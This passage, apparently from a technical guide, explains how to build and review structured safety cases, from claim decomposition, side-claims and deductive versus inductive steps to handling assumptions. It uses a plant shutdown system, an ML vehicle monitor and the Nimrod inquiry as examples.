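The owner has worded each sub-claim in terms of what the next part needs, which shows that the system can miss its limit even when every part meets its specification. A sensor that reads 2°C too low is within its specification, but if the temperature rises by only 0.1°C a second, it will be 20 seconds late in reading 500°C. If two of the three sensors read that low, the system will miss its limit. The owner could fix this by calibrating the sensors to read up to 4°C high and never low, though this would cause a few unnecessary shutdowns.

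The next level divides the claim about the sensors. The argument step is a composite of decomposition and calculation.

```
CLAIM      On at most 4 demands in 10,000, fewer than two
           of the three sensors read above 500°C within
           3 seconds.
              ^
              |
ARGUMENT   Divide sensor failures into separate and shared
           ones, and add their probabilities.
              ^
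              |
              +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Apart from shared causes,
              |    the sensors fail independently.
              |
              +--- SUB-CLAIM: Each sensor fails separately
              |    on at most 1 demand in 100, even just
              |    before its yearly test.
              |
              +--- SUB-CLAIM: A shared cause disables two or
                   more sensors on at most 1 demand in
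                   10,000.
```

The chance that at least two of the three fail independently is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. Shared causes add 1 in 10,000, bringing the total to about 4 in 10,000.

The owner can stop dividing the claim about separate failures, because calibration and test records could directly support or refute it. The owner should divide the claim about shared causes further, because no plant has enough demands to observe something that happens once in 10,000 of them. Each sub-claim should cover one hazard, such as a fire or a calibration mistake that affects all three sensors.

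### How division goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to leave something out. For example, the owner's list of parts does not include a power supply. If the computer needs electricity to send a trip signal, a power cut could disable the system even if all four sub-claims were true. The owner has to add a sub-claim about power or show that the valves close by themselves when the power fails. Lists of hazards have the same weakness, because an argument that covers every listed hazard does not show that the list is complete.

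Overlapping parts are harmless in some arguments. If an author shows that an aircraft is safe in takeoff and in climb, it doesn't matter if the two overlap by ten seconds. Overlap is dangerous when the author multiplies probabilities. Suppose that two sensors each fail on 1 demand in 100, and the author concludes that they fail together on 1 in 10,000. If they share a power supply that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, they fail together at least ten times as often as the author concluded.

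A sub-claim can also repeat its parent in different words. If an author supports "the system is reliable" with "the system rarely fails", anyone who doubts the parent will doubt the sub-claim for the same reason. Concretion can look similar because it may also have a single sub-claim, but it adds a definition or a number that someone can check.

Authors also mix claims about process, meaning how developers built the system, with claims about how the system behaves. Bishop and colleagues say that a case based purely on behaviour needs no claims about process. Its author can still use process evidence where it affects a claim about behaviour. For example, records of careful testing make the test results more believable.

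### Rushby's reworked control-system argument

The control system with separate branches for hazards and software, which Rushby criticised, comes from the GSN community's standard. In outline, the argument is:

```
Control system is acceptably safe to operate
 |
 +-- All hazards eliminated or adequately mitigated
 |    +-- H1 eliminated
 |    |     (formal verification)
 |    +-- H2 below 1 in 1,000,000 per year
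 |    |     (fault-tree analysis)
 |    +-- H3 below 1 in 1,000 per year
 |          (fault-tree analysis)
 |
 +-- Software developed to appropriate integrity level
      +-- Primary system at level 4
      |     (process evidence)
      +-- Secondary system at level 2
            (process evidence)
```

H1, H2 and H3 are the system's hazards. A fault-tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Level 4 is the most rigorous integrity level.

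Rushby guessed that H2 and H3 involved subsystems that contained software, and that the fault-tree analyses already assumed some rate of software failure. The details might have been in the written justifications, but then the diagram would not have given an accurate overview of the argument. His version removes the software branch:

```
Control system is acceptably safe to operate
 |
 +-- H1 eliminated
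 |     (formal verification)
 +-- H2 below 1 in 1,000,000 per year
 |     (fault-tree analysis, assuming that the
 |      primary software is at level 4)
 +-- H3 below 1 in 1,000 per year
       (fault-tree analysis, assuming that the
        secondary software is at level 2)
```

Suppose an auditor finds that the secondary software reached only level 1. In the original, this undermines a general claim about software, and the reader has to work out which hazards it affects. In Rushby's version, it casts doubt on the figure for H3 but not on the one for H2.

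The new version depends on his guess that the software helps to control other hazards. If the software instead causes hazards of its own, the case needs a different structure. Both versions also assume that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, which needs support from a hazard analysis.

Rushby points out another flaw in the original argument, which his version keeps. Both versions treat the hazards as independent and ignore combinations. If H2 were a loss of cooling and H3 a failed alarm, each might be tolerable at its stated rate. But one electrical fault could cause both, and the operators would not know that the plant was overheating. The argument would need a sub-claim about the two hazards occurring together.

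## Justifying each step: the warrant and the side-claim

The plant's owner has split the claim about the shutdown system into four sub-claims, one each for its sensors, software, wiring and valves, but has not written down why these four are enough. Gaps like this seem to be common. Bishop and colleagues write that they often find software safety cases in which the link between evidence and claim is tenuous.

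### Where the warrant goes

Suppose an engineer concludes that a metre-long steel rod will lengthen by about a millimetre when heated by 80°C. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant is the law of thermal expansion, and the backing is the measurements that established the law for steel.

In their 2004 account of CAE, Bishop and colleagues combined the warrant and backing in the argument node and distinguished three kinds of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a yes or a no, as a formal proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly linked to the claim, such as staff experience. Other things being equal, they preferred deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic ones to qualitative ones.

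The trouble with a single node is that it can hide what the author has checked. If the node contains only "add the response times of the parts", a reader can't tell whether the author knows that each part runs only once or has just taken it for granted. With the CAE blocks, the author puts conditions like this in a side-claim, which someone can judge true or false, and puts the reasoning in a written justification attached to the step. Toulmin's elements then correspond roughly to these parts of a case:

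| Toulmin's element | In the 2004 account | In the block form |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Argument node | The written justification |
| Backing | Argument node | Support for the side-claim, or an established theory that the justification cites |
| Rebuttal | No node | A side-claim that rules out the exception |
| Qualifier | No node | A probability inside the claim, or a label marking the step as less than certain |

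For example, Toulmin would add "unless his parents were aliens" to the argument that Harry is British. A CAE author would write the side-claim "Harry's parents were not aliens" and look for the parents' papers to support it. Rushby similarly compares a rebuttal to a negated assumption. In his 2015 drawing of a block, he calls the side-claim a "side-warrant" and still gives backing its own optional node.

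In the other blocks, as in decomposition, the side-claim and the sub-claims together imply the parent claim. If the side-claim or any sub-claim is false, the step doesn't support the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the side-claim separate because the owner uses the sub-claims to describe how well the parts work, and the side-claim to explain why those are the right things to ask about.

Sometimes a sub-claim has no meaning unless the side-claim is true. Rushby's example is "x divided by y is more than 3", which makes no sense if y is 0. He suggests that readers interpret each sub-claim assuming that the ones listed before it are true. This avoids circular reasoning because each sub-claim can then depend only on earlier ones.

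### Writing a side-claim

For a decomposition, the author usually has to state in the side-claim that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Some arguments also require that the parts don't overlap.

In their manifesto for Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby use three sub-claims to support the claim that a test process is sound: the method of judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers ran the actual software. Their side-claim is that nothing else threatens the process's soundness, and they want evidence for it, much as they would want a hazard analysis for a machine.

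One way to check a side-claim like this is to compare it with someone else's list of what can go wrong. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, gives six ways testing can mislead. Most fit under the three sub-claims, but one, the corruption of results between collection and analysis, does not. The testers could follow a sound procedure on the right software, judge every result correctly, and still send the analyst a damaged file. To cover this, the author would need to add a fourth sub-claim or define "procedure" broadly enough to include the handling of results.

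For a decomposition by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim is that the analysts have identified all the hazards and that the argument considers them individually and in combination. An author who had to write this side-claim for Rushby's reworked control-system argument would probably have noticed that the argument had no sub-claim about H2 and H3 occurring together. To support the side-claim, they suggest evidence that the analysts diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Doing so makes a complete list of hazards more likely but can't guarantee one.

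For a substitution, the author should name the respects in which the two objects are equivalent. "Release 4.2 of the shutdown software is equivalent to release 4.1" is a poor side-claim because the wording on the operators' screen is different, and a reader has to guess which differences are harmless. A better one is "For every sequence of temperature readings, release 4.2 sends a trip signal whenever release 4.1 would, and no later." This still needs evidence because, for example, a new message longer than the memory set aside for it might overwrite a temperature reading.

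The bigger the difference between the two objects, the harder the side-claim is to support. Under the aircraft software guidelines DO-178C, developers of more critical software have to write both high-level and low-level requirements, while developers at level D, which is less critical, need only the high-level ones. The argument at level D therefore has to go directly from the program to the high-level requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this larger step to make the side-claim hard to justify.

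### The side-claim for the shutdown system

The owner can now complete the step from the four parts to the whole system:

```
CLAIM      On at most 1 demand in 1,000, the system
           fails to stop the plant within 10 seconds.
              ^
              |
ARGUMENT   Divide the system into four parts, and add
           their probabilities of failure.
              ^
              |
              +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Whenever all four parts do
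              |    their jobs in the time allowed, the
              |    plant stops within 10 seconds. The four
              |    sub-claims cover the same demands as
              |    the claim above.
              |
              +--- SUB-CLAIMS: The sensors, software,
                   wiring and valves fail on at most 4, 1,
                   1 and 4 demands in 10,000.
```

The written justification might read, "If the side-claim is true, the system can fail on a demand only if at least one part fails on that demand. The probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' separate failure probabilities. That sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000."

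The owner doesn't need to show that the four parts fail independently, because the sum is an upper limit either way. The division of the sensors did need independence, because the owner multiplied probabilities there. Adding independence to this side-claim "to be safe" would require the owner to prove something difficult that the step doesn't use. Rushby similarly thinks that unnecessary sub-claims are likely to complicate the justification for a step without strengthening it.

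The missing power supply matters to the first sentence of the side-claim. If a power cut could stop the trip signal while all four parts were working as described, the side-claim would be false. The times allowed for the parts also add up to exactly 10 seconds, which leaves no time for an unlisted relay between the computer and the valves.

The second sentence also prevents the mistake of applying test results to conditions the tests didn't cover. The main claim covers normal operating power and temperature rises of up to 5°C a second. If the valve supplier tested the valves only in cold water, a figure of 4 failures in 10,000 might be correct for those tests but too low for this plant.

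### When a side-claim needs its own supporting tree

Bloomfield and Rushby allow an author to support a side-claim with an argument of its own, make it the top-level claim of a separate case, or leave it unsupported as an explicit assumption.

They also distinguish between what people believe because they understand the justification and what people believe because of evidence. This suggests a practical test: could someone who had never seen the plant check the point? Anyone who knows some probability can check that the sum is an upper limit, so the written justification is enough for that. Nobody can tell from an armchair whether the valves close when the power fails. The owner should therefore put facts like this in the side-claim and support them separately:

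```
SIDE-CLAIM (as above)
 |
 +-- Stopping the plant needs only the four parts and
 |   electrical power.
 |     (analysis of the design drawings)
 +-- When the power fails, the valves close by
 |   themselves within 10 seconds.
 |     (test with the power cut off)
 +-- The tests of each part covered the plant's
     operating conditions.
       (comparison of the test conditions)
```

This new step also needs a justification, and perhaps another side-claim. The process could repeat many times. The author can reasonably stop when a reader can accept the step just by understanding it, when evidence directly supports the side-claim, or when the author would rather state an assumption.

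A separate case is useful when several arguments rely on the same side-claim. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that authors often work out a theory of, say, sound testing in the middle of a larger case. They recommend developing such theories separately, so that specialists can review them once and other authors can reuse them. The owner would then only have to show that the plant's tests meet the theory's conditions.

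Published examples can make justifying each step look like less work than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side-claims from the outline arguments in their 2021 templates for autonomous systems, but they warn that a real case would have to include and justify them.

### Replacing a property with requirements

In full, the templates' step from a property to a set of requirements looks like this:

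```
CLAIM C1   The object has property P.
              ^
              |
              +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Meeting requirements R is
              |    enough to give the object property P.
              |      |
              |      +-- R is well-defined.
              |      +-- R is complete.
              |      +-- R is valid.
              |
CLAIM C2   The object meets requirements R.
```

Everything below C2 is about whether the engineers built what the requirements describe. Only the side-claim covers whether the requirements are the right ones.

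Requirements are well-defined if they are feasible and meet accepted standards of quality, such as being unambiguous and verifiable. They are complete if they address every relevant safety issue, including those in maintenance and disposal. They are valid if they cover the behaviour needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that these three properties overlap, but argue that the case needs all of them. For example, requirements can be clearly written and still specify the wrong thing.

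Clear writing is part of the side-claim because people can interpret a vague requirement differently. Suppose a requirement is that the vehicle "stops promptly for pedestrians". The engineers might meet it by stopping within four seconds, while the safety analysts had assumed one second. C2 would then be true in the engineers' sense but would not support C1.

Machine learning makes the supporting tree harder to complete. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to a particular part of the design. In a neural network, Bloomfield and colleagues note, the engineer may be able to trace the requirement only to the whole network or to a broad set of training data. It may also be impossible to show that the system always meets a requirement, so they recommend setting a threshold for acceptable performance and justifying any shortfall.

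### A safety monitor with three guards

The larger fragment concerns a vehicle that uses machine learning to recognise objects in camera images. Since it is hard to show that the recogniser is reliable enough on its own, the design adds a monitor made of conventional software. The monitor has several guards that check for signs of trouble and can trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping.

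- An environment guard looks for conditions unlike those in the training data. A simple one could use a light sensor to detect that it is too dark.
- A health guard checks the recogniser itself, for instance by making small changes to an image and seeing whether the answer changes.
- A behaviour guard compares the system's behaviour with known limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather.

Splitting the claim into one sub-claim for each guard isn't enough, because all three guards could work as designed and still miss a danger. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at normal speed on a clear day, and an object that was never in the training data lies on the road. The recogniser may give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered image, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues say that this kind of health check can't replace an environment guard. The vehicle may not stop unless the environment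 guard can detect more than poor light.

The side-claim therefore has to be that the three guards together detect what they need to. Bloomfield and colleagues first support it with evidence from modelling and analysis. They then show how the argument grows when someone challenges it:

```
SIDE-CLAIM   The combination of guards is adequate.
 |
 +-- In the model, the combined guards are adequate.
 |     (results of modelling and analysis)
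 +-- The model is a valid guide to the real vehicle.
 +-- Doubts about the guards' measures of confidence and
     the detail of the model have been resolved.
```

This diagram simplifies theirs. One doubt they raise is that an attacker could feed the vehicle strange inputs to trigger a guard. The guard would be working correctly, but the attacker could keep forcing the vehicle to slow down or stop.

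A side-claim about a combination often depends on the parts failing independently. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9. Recall is the share of real objects that a sensor finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. They calculate that a majority vote would raise both to 0.991. For recall, this is the chance that at least three of the five find an object. But if all five sensors learned from data that left out some type of object, they might all miss it, and the vote would be no better than a single sensor. Rain is less of a problem because it tends to cause inconsistent errors, which the system is more likely to detect. The same concern applies to the monitor, since one dirty lens could cause errors in both a guard and the recogniser if they use the same camera.

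### The case for inductive steps

All the steps so far are meant to be deductive, which means the claim must be true if the sub-claims and side-claim are true. In an inductive step, the sub-claims and side-claim make the claim likely but don't guarantee it. People who write about safety cases disagree about whether inductive steps are acceptable.

Toulmin's case against formal logic rests partly on the fact that people often have good reasons for a conclusion without being certain of it. One of his examples, as Rushby retells it, is:

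- Scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics.
- Peterson is a Swede.
- So, almost certainly, Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.

This seems like perfectly good reasoning, even though both premises could be true and Peterson could still be a Catholic.

Many safety researchers think their own arguments are mostly inductive. Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2011 that inductive arguments typically dominate in safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* repeats the point in 2025, on the ground that nobody can prove a safety claim with absolute certainty.

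A more general argument comes from the philosophy of science, and Rushby attributes it to Carl Hempel. Under the law of thermal expansion, a rod gets longer when heated, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering on its end, and so on. Nobody can list every exception. If even a law of physics has this problem, then "the plant stops whenever all four parts work" surely has it too, and it would be more honest to call every step inductive. Philosophers disagree about this argument, and some reject it outright.

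### Rushby's reply

Rushby accepts that a whole safety case is inductive, because evidence never proves a claim about the world with certainty. He thinks the doubt should be confined to the steps that attach evidence, and that every step from sub-claims to a claim should be deductive.

His main argument starts from an inductive step in which premises p1 to pn suggest a claim c. There must be some further premise, a, that would guarantee c when added to the others. If nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows anything about a, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. So if a is missing, the author must know nothing about it and can't estimate how much doubt it adds.

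He also argues that inductive steps make a case harder to review. Reviewers can check a deductive step without looking at the rest of the case. An author who labels a step inductive admits that it has a gap. If the gap doesn't matter, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, reviewers can't check the step on its own.

Rushby doubts that calling the step inductive helps with Hempel's endless exceptions, since the unknown ones remain unknown. If an author writes "these are the conditions, but there may be others", a reviewer has little to attack. Reviewers will try harder to find an exception if the author commits to "these are the only conditions that matter". Rushby concedes that such a claim is hubris as philosophy, but he thinks it leads to better reviews.

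The practical objection is that deductive steps are hard to write. Rushby answers that this may reflect how hard it is to show that a system is safe. Authors can also choose sub-claims that make the steps easier to write, much as mathematicians choose intermediate results that make a proof easier. An author might still have good evidence only for sub-claims that suggest the claim is true, and poor evidence for the sub-claims that would guarantee it. Rushby considers neither option satisfactory and says the engineers should change the design if they can't find a better argument.

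Assurance 2.0 takes a slightly softer position than his. The manifesto's rule is that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Bloomfield and Rushby later tell authors to flag any step that remains inductive and take special care over it. While a system is still in development, an author can attach a placeholder side-claim meaning "something missing here" as a reminder that the step is unfinished. This makes the step deductive in form, but no evidence supports the side-claim.

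Bloomfield and Rushby call this style of argument Natural Language Deductivism. Critics coined the name as an insult, but Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it "with pride". The argument's premises are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too.

### Testing both views on the Swede

One candidate for the missing premise in the argument about Peterson is "Peterson is not one of the few Swedes who are Roman Catholics". Adding it makes the argument deductive but useless, because nobody could establish the premise without finding out Peterson's religion, and then they wouldn't need the argument.

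It works better to put the uncertainty into the claim. Suppose that at most 2% of Swedes are Roman Catholics:

```
CLAIM      The probability that Peterson is a Roman
           Catholic is at most 2%.
              ^
              |
              +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Someone picked Peterson at
              |    random from all Swedes.
              |
              +--- SUB-CLAIM: At most 2% of Swedes are
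              |    Roman Catholics.
              |
              +--- SUB-CLAIM: Peterson is a Swede.
```

This step is deductive, and it keeps Toulmin's "almost certainly" as a number. It also shows that Rushby's argument is a little too strong, because the share of Catholics among Swedes gives an estimate of part of the doubt in the original argument.

The rest of the doubt fits his description better. If the speaker met Peterson at a seminary in Rome, both of Toulmin's premises are still true, but Peterson is probably a Catholic. Writing down the side-claim prompts the listener to ask where the two of them met, which nothing in Toulmin's version does.

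A defender of Toulmin could reply that people don't usually meet Swedes by random selection. A more realistic side-claim would be that nothing else about Peterson makes him more likely than other Swedes to be a Catholic, but nobody can check everything about him. This is Hempel's problem again, and I don't think the deductive form solves it. But that form does show a reviewer where to look, which matters more in a safety case than in the Peterson example. Suppose the owner argues that a model of valve has a record of rarely sticking, that the plant uses this model, and that its valves will therefore almost certainly work. A reviewer might accept this, but would probably be more careful with the side-claim "Conditions at this plant are no harder on valves than conditions where the record comes from", especially if the plant is by the sea.

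An author can easily follow the rule, though, by adding the side-claim "If the sub-claims are true, the claim is true", which makes any step deductive. The owner's earlier side-claim, that any system meeting the precise claim is adequately safe for this plant, had much the same form. It was acceptable only because the owner then had to support it with a study of the whole plant. If an author leaves such a side-claim unsupported, the step is no more convincing than an inductive one.

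### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins and colleagues deal with doubts about the steps differently. They complain that people writing safety arguments include anything that might bear on safety, mixing claims about the system with reasons to trust the argument. These arguments are often long and rambling, and important omissions are easy to miss.

One proposal uses two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument contains the reasons to believe the safety argument. Small black squares on the safety diagram, called assurance claim points, show where the two arguments connect. A square can be on a link to an inference, to a piece of evidence, or to context, which is background information such as a list of hazards.

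At each square, the author has to show that there are grounds for believing the point, that someone has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are acceptable. To decide whether a gap is acceptable, the author considers how likely it is that evidence against the point exists, and how much it would weaken the safety argument if the point were false.

Hawkins and colleagues use an imaginary insulin pump as their example. The safety argument covers hazards such as low blood sugar, infection and electric shock. One point in the confidence argument is that the design document accurately describes the pump. A possible gap is that the word processor corrupted the document. They answer that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. Another gap is that a patient might alter the pump. They answer that nobody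 has reported tampering, and they also cite the pump's internal checks.

They report that in their early experience this made arguments clearer and the main argument smaller. They add that if a large case has too many points to cover, authors should start with those that matter most for reducing risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* keeps the separation and adds a third kind of argument, about how people operate the system.

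Rushby agrees that reasons for confidence should stay out of the main argument, but he accepts assurance claim points only for evidence. For an inference, he thinks the written justification is enough. If a supposed reason for confidence rules out a way the inference could fail, it is a missing premise and belongs in the step. Otherwise, he suspects it serves no purpose. On context, he follows Patrick Graydon, one of Hawkins's co-authors, who later argued that context should only define terms. Definitions can't be true or false, so context of this kind needs no reasons for confidence.

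In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues treat the list of hazards as context and argue separately that it is complete. If the list merely defines "credible hazard", as Rushby prefers, it can't be wrong, but controlling every hazard on it might not make the pump safe. The claim that the list is complete then has to become a side-claim of the decomposition, so both approaches require an argument for completeness.

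The choice affects what happens if an engineer finds a new hazard. In a CAE case, the side-claim becomes false, and the claim that the pump is safe loses its support until someone repairs the argument. With separate arguments, the safety diagram can look the same while the confidence argument gets weaker. A reader who looks only at the safety diagram might miss the change, so the CAE arrangement seems safer for anything the conclusion depends on.

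Rushby also objects that Hawkins and colleagues give no guidance on how much a confidence argument contributes. This is a bit harsh, since their two questions about gaps are useful for deciding how much support a side-claim needs. The shutdown system's owner could apply them to the claim that the valves close when the power fails. There could easily be evidence against this claim, because a spring can weaken over ten years. If the claim were false, a single power cut could disable the whole system, so the owner should repeat the test every year.

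## Finding and handling assumptions

The owner of the shutdown system has now written side-claims, but some claims in the case still have no supporting argument or evidence. In CAE, a claim that an author asserts without justification becomes an assumption. This rule appears in both *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check.

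Under this rule, even an obviously true claim is an assumption if nothing in the case supports it. Calling it an assumption means that readers have to decide whether to accept it without help from the case, and isn't a criticism of the claim.

### What counts as an assumption

A claim is a side-claim because of its place in an argument step, and it is an assumption because it has no support, so it can be both. It is also easy to confuse assumptions with definitions, evidence and residual doubts. The plant's behaviour in a power cut gives an example of each:

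| Item | Example | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | "When the power fails, the valves close within 10 seconds", with nothing beneath it | Why should anyone believe this? |
| Supported side-claim | The same sentence, with a test beneath it | Is the test enough? |
| Definition | "Power failure" means the loss of both the mains and the battery | Is this what the claim needs the term to mean? |
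| Evidence | The report of the test | Is the report reliable, and does it apply to these valves? |
| Residual doubt | A spring might weaken between yearly tests, and the owner has considered this and accepted it | Was the owner right to accept it? |

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which describes a method for debate between AI agents, also separates assumptions from evidence by how an opponent can challenge them. An opponent can question the source of evidence, the quality of the sample, or whether the evidence applies to the claim. Agents have to label each assumption as foundational, empirical, methodological or scoping, because they could otherwise mislabel a premise to avoid the right kind of challenge.

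Someone writing a safety case can do the same thing by accident. If they list "the temperature never rises by more than 5°C a second" under "context", a reviewer may treat it as a definition and not ask for evidence, even though it is a statement about the plant that could be false.

Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes use "assumption" more loosely. When a claim rests on both evidence and sub-claims, they usually prefer to read the sub-claims as side-claims that "function as assumptions". For instance, a test report supports a claim about software release 4.2 only if the testers ran release 4.2. Readers take this side-claim for granted while they weigh the report, even if the owner has supported it elsewhere. The CAE rule counts it as an assumption only if the owner has not supported it.

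### How the exchange standard marks assumptions

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), from the industry standards body OMG (Object Management Group), is a standard format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools. Every claim in SACM has a declaration, which *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes as a way to distinguish claims by what their authors intend them to be.

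| Declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | The default. Readers can expect a supporting argument, though the author may not have finished it |
| needsSupport | The author knows that the claim needs more evidence or argument |
| assumed | The author offers no evidence or argument for the claim |
| axiomatic | The author deliberately declares the claim true as an axiom |
| defeated | Counter-evidence has defeated the claim |
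| asCited | The claim cites another claim, which supports it |

OMG allows the same declarations on the links between nodes, including inferences and links to evidence. The owner could therefore mark the step from the four parts to the whole system as assumed, so that the case would not look complete just because all four sub-claims had excellent support.

A program can list everything an author has marked as assumed, but it can't find assumptions the author didn't notice. If a claim has the default label and nothing beneath it, the author may be planning to support it or may have forgotten about it. The "axiomatic" label is also easy to misuse, since it suits a truth of arithmetic but not a claim that valves will close.

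Labeling a claim "assumed" doesn't explain why anyone should accept it. *Symposium* (2026), a specification for the records of AI agents that do scientific research, also requires the author of an assumption to explain what role it plays in the argument and why it is plausible. This seems like a good rule for safety cases too, because an author who has to write down a reason is likely to notice when there isn't one.

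### A search for hidden assumptions

An author or reviewer can look for assumptions in four places:

1. **Unsupported leaves.** List every claim at the bottom of the case that has no evidence beneath it.
2. **Omitted side-claims.** For each argument step, imagine that all the sub-claims are true but the claim above them is false. Whatever would explain this is something that the author has assumed won't happen.
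3. **Conditions behind test results.** For each result, list what has to be true for it to apply to the real system, such as the software version, the settings and the kinds of demand.
4. **Conditions of use.** For each condition in the top-level claim, ask who or what keeps the system within it.

Claims that refer to another part of the case need checking, because authors who copy an assumption can end up presenting it as fact. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, lists this among common problems. In its example, an author assumes early on that two safety systems are far enough apart in case of fire, and later sections treat this as established although nobody has shown it.

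Omitted side-claims are a particular problem in abbreviated published diagrams, like those of Bloomfield and colleagues. A reader can't tell whether the author supported the missing side-claim elsewhere, assumed it, or never thought about it. For example, if a diagram divides the safety of a self-driving car into claims about its cameras, software and brakes, the reader can't check whether the list is complete, or whether the cameras and software respond quickly enough to leave the brakes time to work, even if there is good evidence for all three claims.

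*Symposium* points out that any claim may rest on an enormous number of assumptions, some of them about the nature of reality, so the search also needs a stopping point. The owner doesn't need to write down, for example, that the laws of physics will still hold next year. It is reasonable to record an assumption only if it could plausibly be false at this plant and the conclusion would change if it were.

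### What one assumption can cost

Suppose tests support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for temperature rises of up to 5°C a second. The owner then learns that only 99% of real demands fall within this range. In the other 1%, a blocked coolant pipe makes the temperature rise much faster, and nobody has tested the system on such rises.

If the owner uses the figure of 1 in 1,000 for all demands, they are assuming that the system copes with fast rises as well as it does with slow ones. Without this assumption, the cautious approach is to suppose that it fails on every fast rise. The probability of failure on demand is then at most

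0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, or about 1 in 91.

With one demand a year, the owner can promise no better than one unstopped overheating every 91 years on average, instead of one every 1,000 years. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for doubt about a claim, but here the 1% is a share of the demands.

About 91% of the new figure comes from the untested demands, so more tests on slow rises would hardly help:

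| What the owner can show | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|
| The original evidence | 1 in 91 |
| The system fails on at most 1 slow rise in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| The original tests apply to 99.9% of demands | 1 in 500 |
| The system fails on at most 1 fast rise in 10 | 1 in 503 |

Even rough evidence about the fast rises helps much more than very good evidence about the slow ones. The owner could get back to 1 in 1,000 by combining the two kinds of evidence. If the system failed on at most 1 in 2,000 slow rises and 1 in 20 fast rises, the total failure rate would be at most 0.000495 + 0.0005, just under 0.001.

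The 99% also needs support. At one demand a year, observing 100 demands would take a century, so the owner would have to use records from similar plants or an analysis of what makes the temperature rise.

Often nobody knows what share of demands an assumption affects. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest separating the statistical doubt in a result from doubt about the assumptions behind it, then combining the two. They write that methods for combining them are still a research topic, and that the judgement will be qualitative in many situations.

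### Four ways to deal with an assumption

**Supporting the assumption** is the best choice when the conclusion depends heavily on it and evidence is practical to obtain. ONR expects experiments or analysis to validate assumptions about performance. The owner could simulate fast rises, for example, and might find that the system handles them badly. But evidence gathered today can't rule out that someone will change the trip limit eight years from now.

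**The owner can turn an assumption into an enforced operating condition.** This suits assumptions the owner can make true. For example, the owner could lock the trip limit and require two people to approve any change. ONR expects a safety case to identify such conditions, and its inspectors check that someone can trace each one from the documents to the plant. But every condition makes the plant harder to run, and some depend on people following instructions. ONR gives extra scrutiny to cases that use complex or restrictive procedures to make up for weak engineering evidence.

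The owner can **monitor an assumption in service**, since it may be true now but stop being true later. The number of demands a year could increase as the plant ages, so the owner should count them and decide in advance what number would trigger a review. Monitoring works only if the warning comes before the harm. Recording the speed of each rise would be a bad way to check for fast rises, because the first warning might be the accident itself. A coolant flow meter might reveal a blockage earlier.

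**Accepting it as a residual doubt** is reasonable when the assumption would be very expensive to remove and an error would do little harm. Someone has to examine the assumption first, because nobody can accept a doubt they haven't considered. ONR wants weaknesses identified clearly, for instance in the summary, along with measures to address them. It also warns against adding a safety margin for one uncertainty and then using the same margin to cover another. The owner can't accept the assumption about fast rises, because 1 in 91 is far worse than the 1 in 1,000 the plant needs.

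Here is how the owner might deal with four other assumptions:

| Assumption | Where the owner found it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The testers ran the software that is now in the plant | Conditions behind test results | Support it by comparing the two programs |
| Nobody changes the trip limit | Conditions of use | Enforce it with a lock |
| The plant has about one demand a year | Unsupported leaf | Monitor it, and review the case if there are four in a year |
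| A valve spring that passes its yearly test will work until the next one | Unsupported leaf | Accept it, because it matters only if the power fails during a demand |

The last decision may be a mistake. If the coolant pumps run on the same power supply, a power cut would stop them and make the temperature rise. The demand and the power failure would then happen together, and the plant would need its springs. The owner should check whether the pumps share the supply before accepting the doubt, and test the springs more often if they do.

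### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, covered both the fire and the aircraft's safety case.

The original manufacturers had written the safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of its risks were not closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started. Army Technology reported that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion there as "improbable". The project team's leader later said that the grade should have been higher, which would have led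 to further action.

The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". It concludes that this assumption fatally undermined the work on the safety case. With proper skill and care, it says, the people preparing the safety case would have found the fire risk and the accident would not have happened. The assumption was not the only cause, since Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, including poor design, an ageing fleet and funding cuts.

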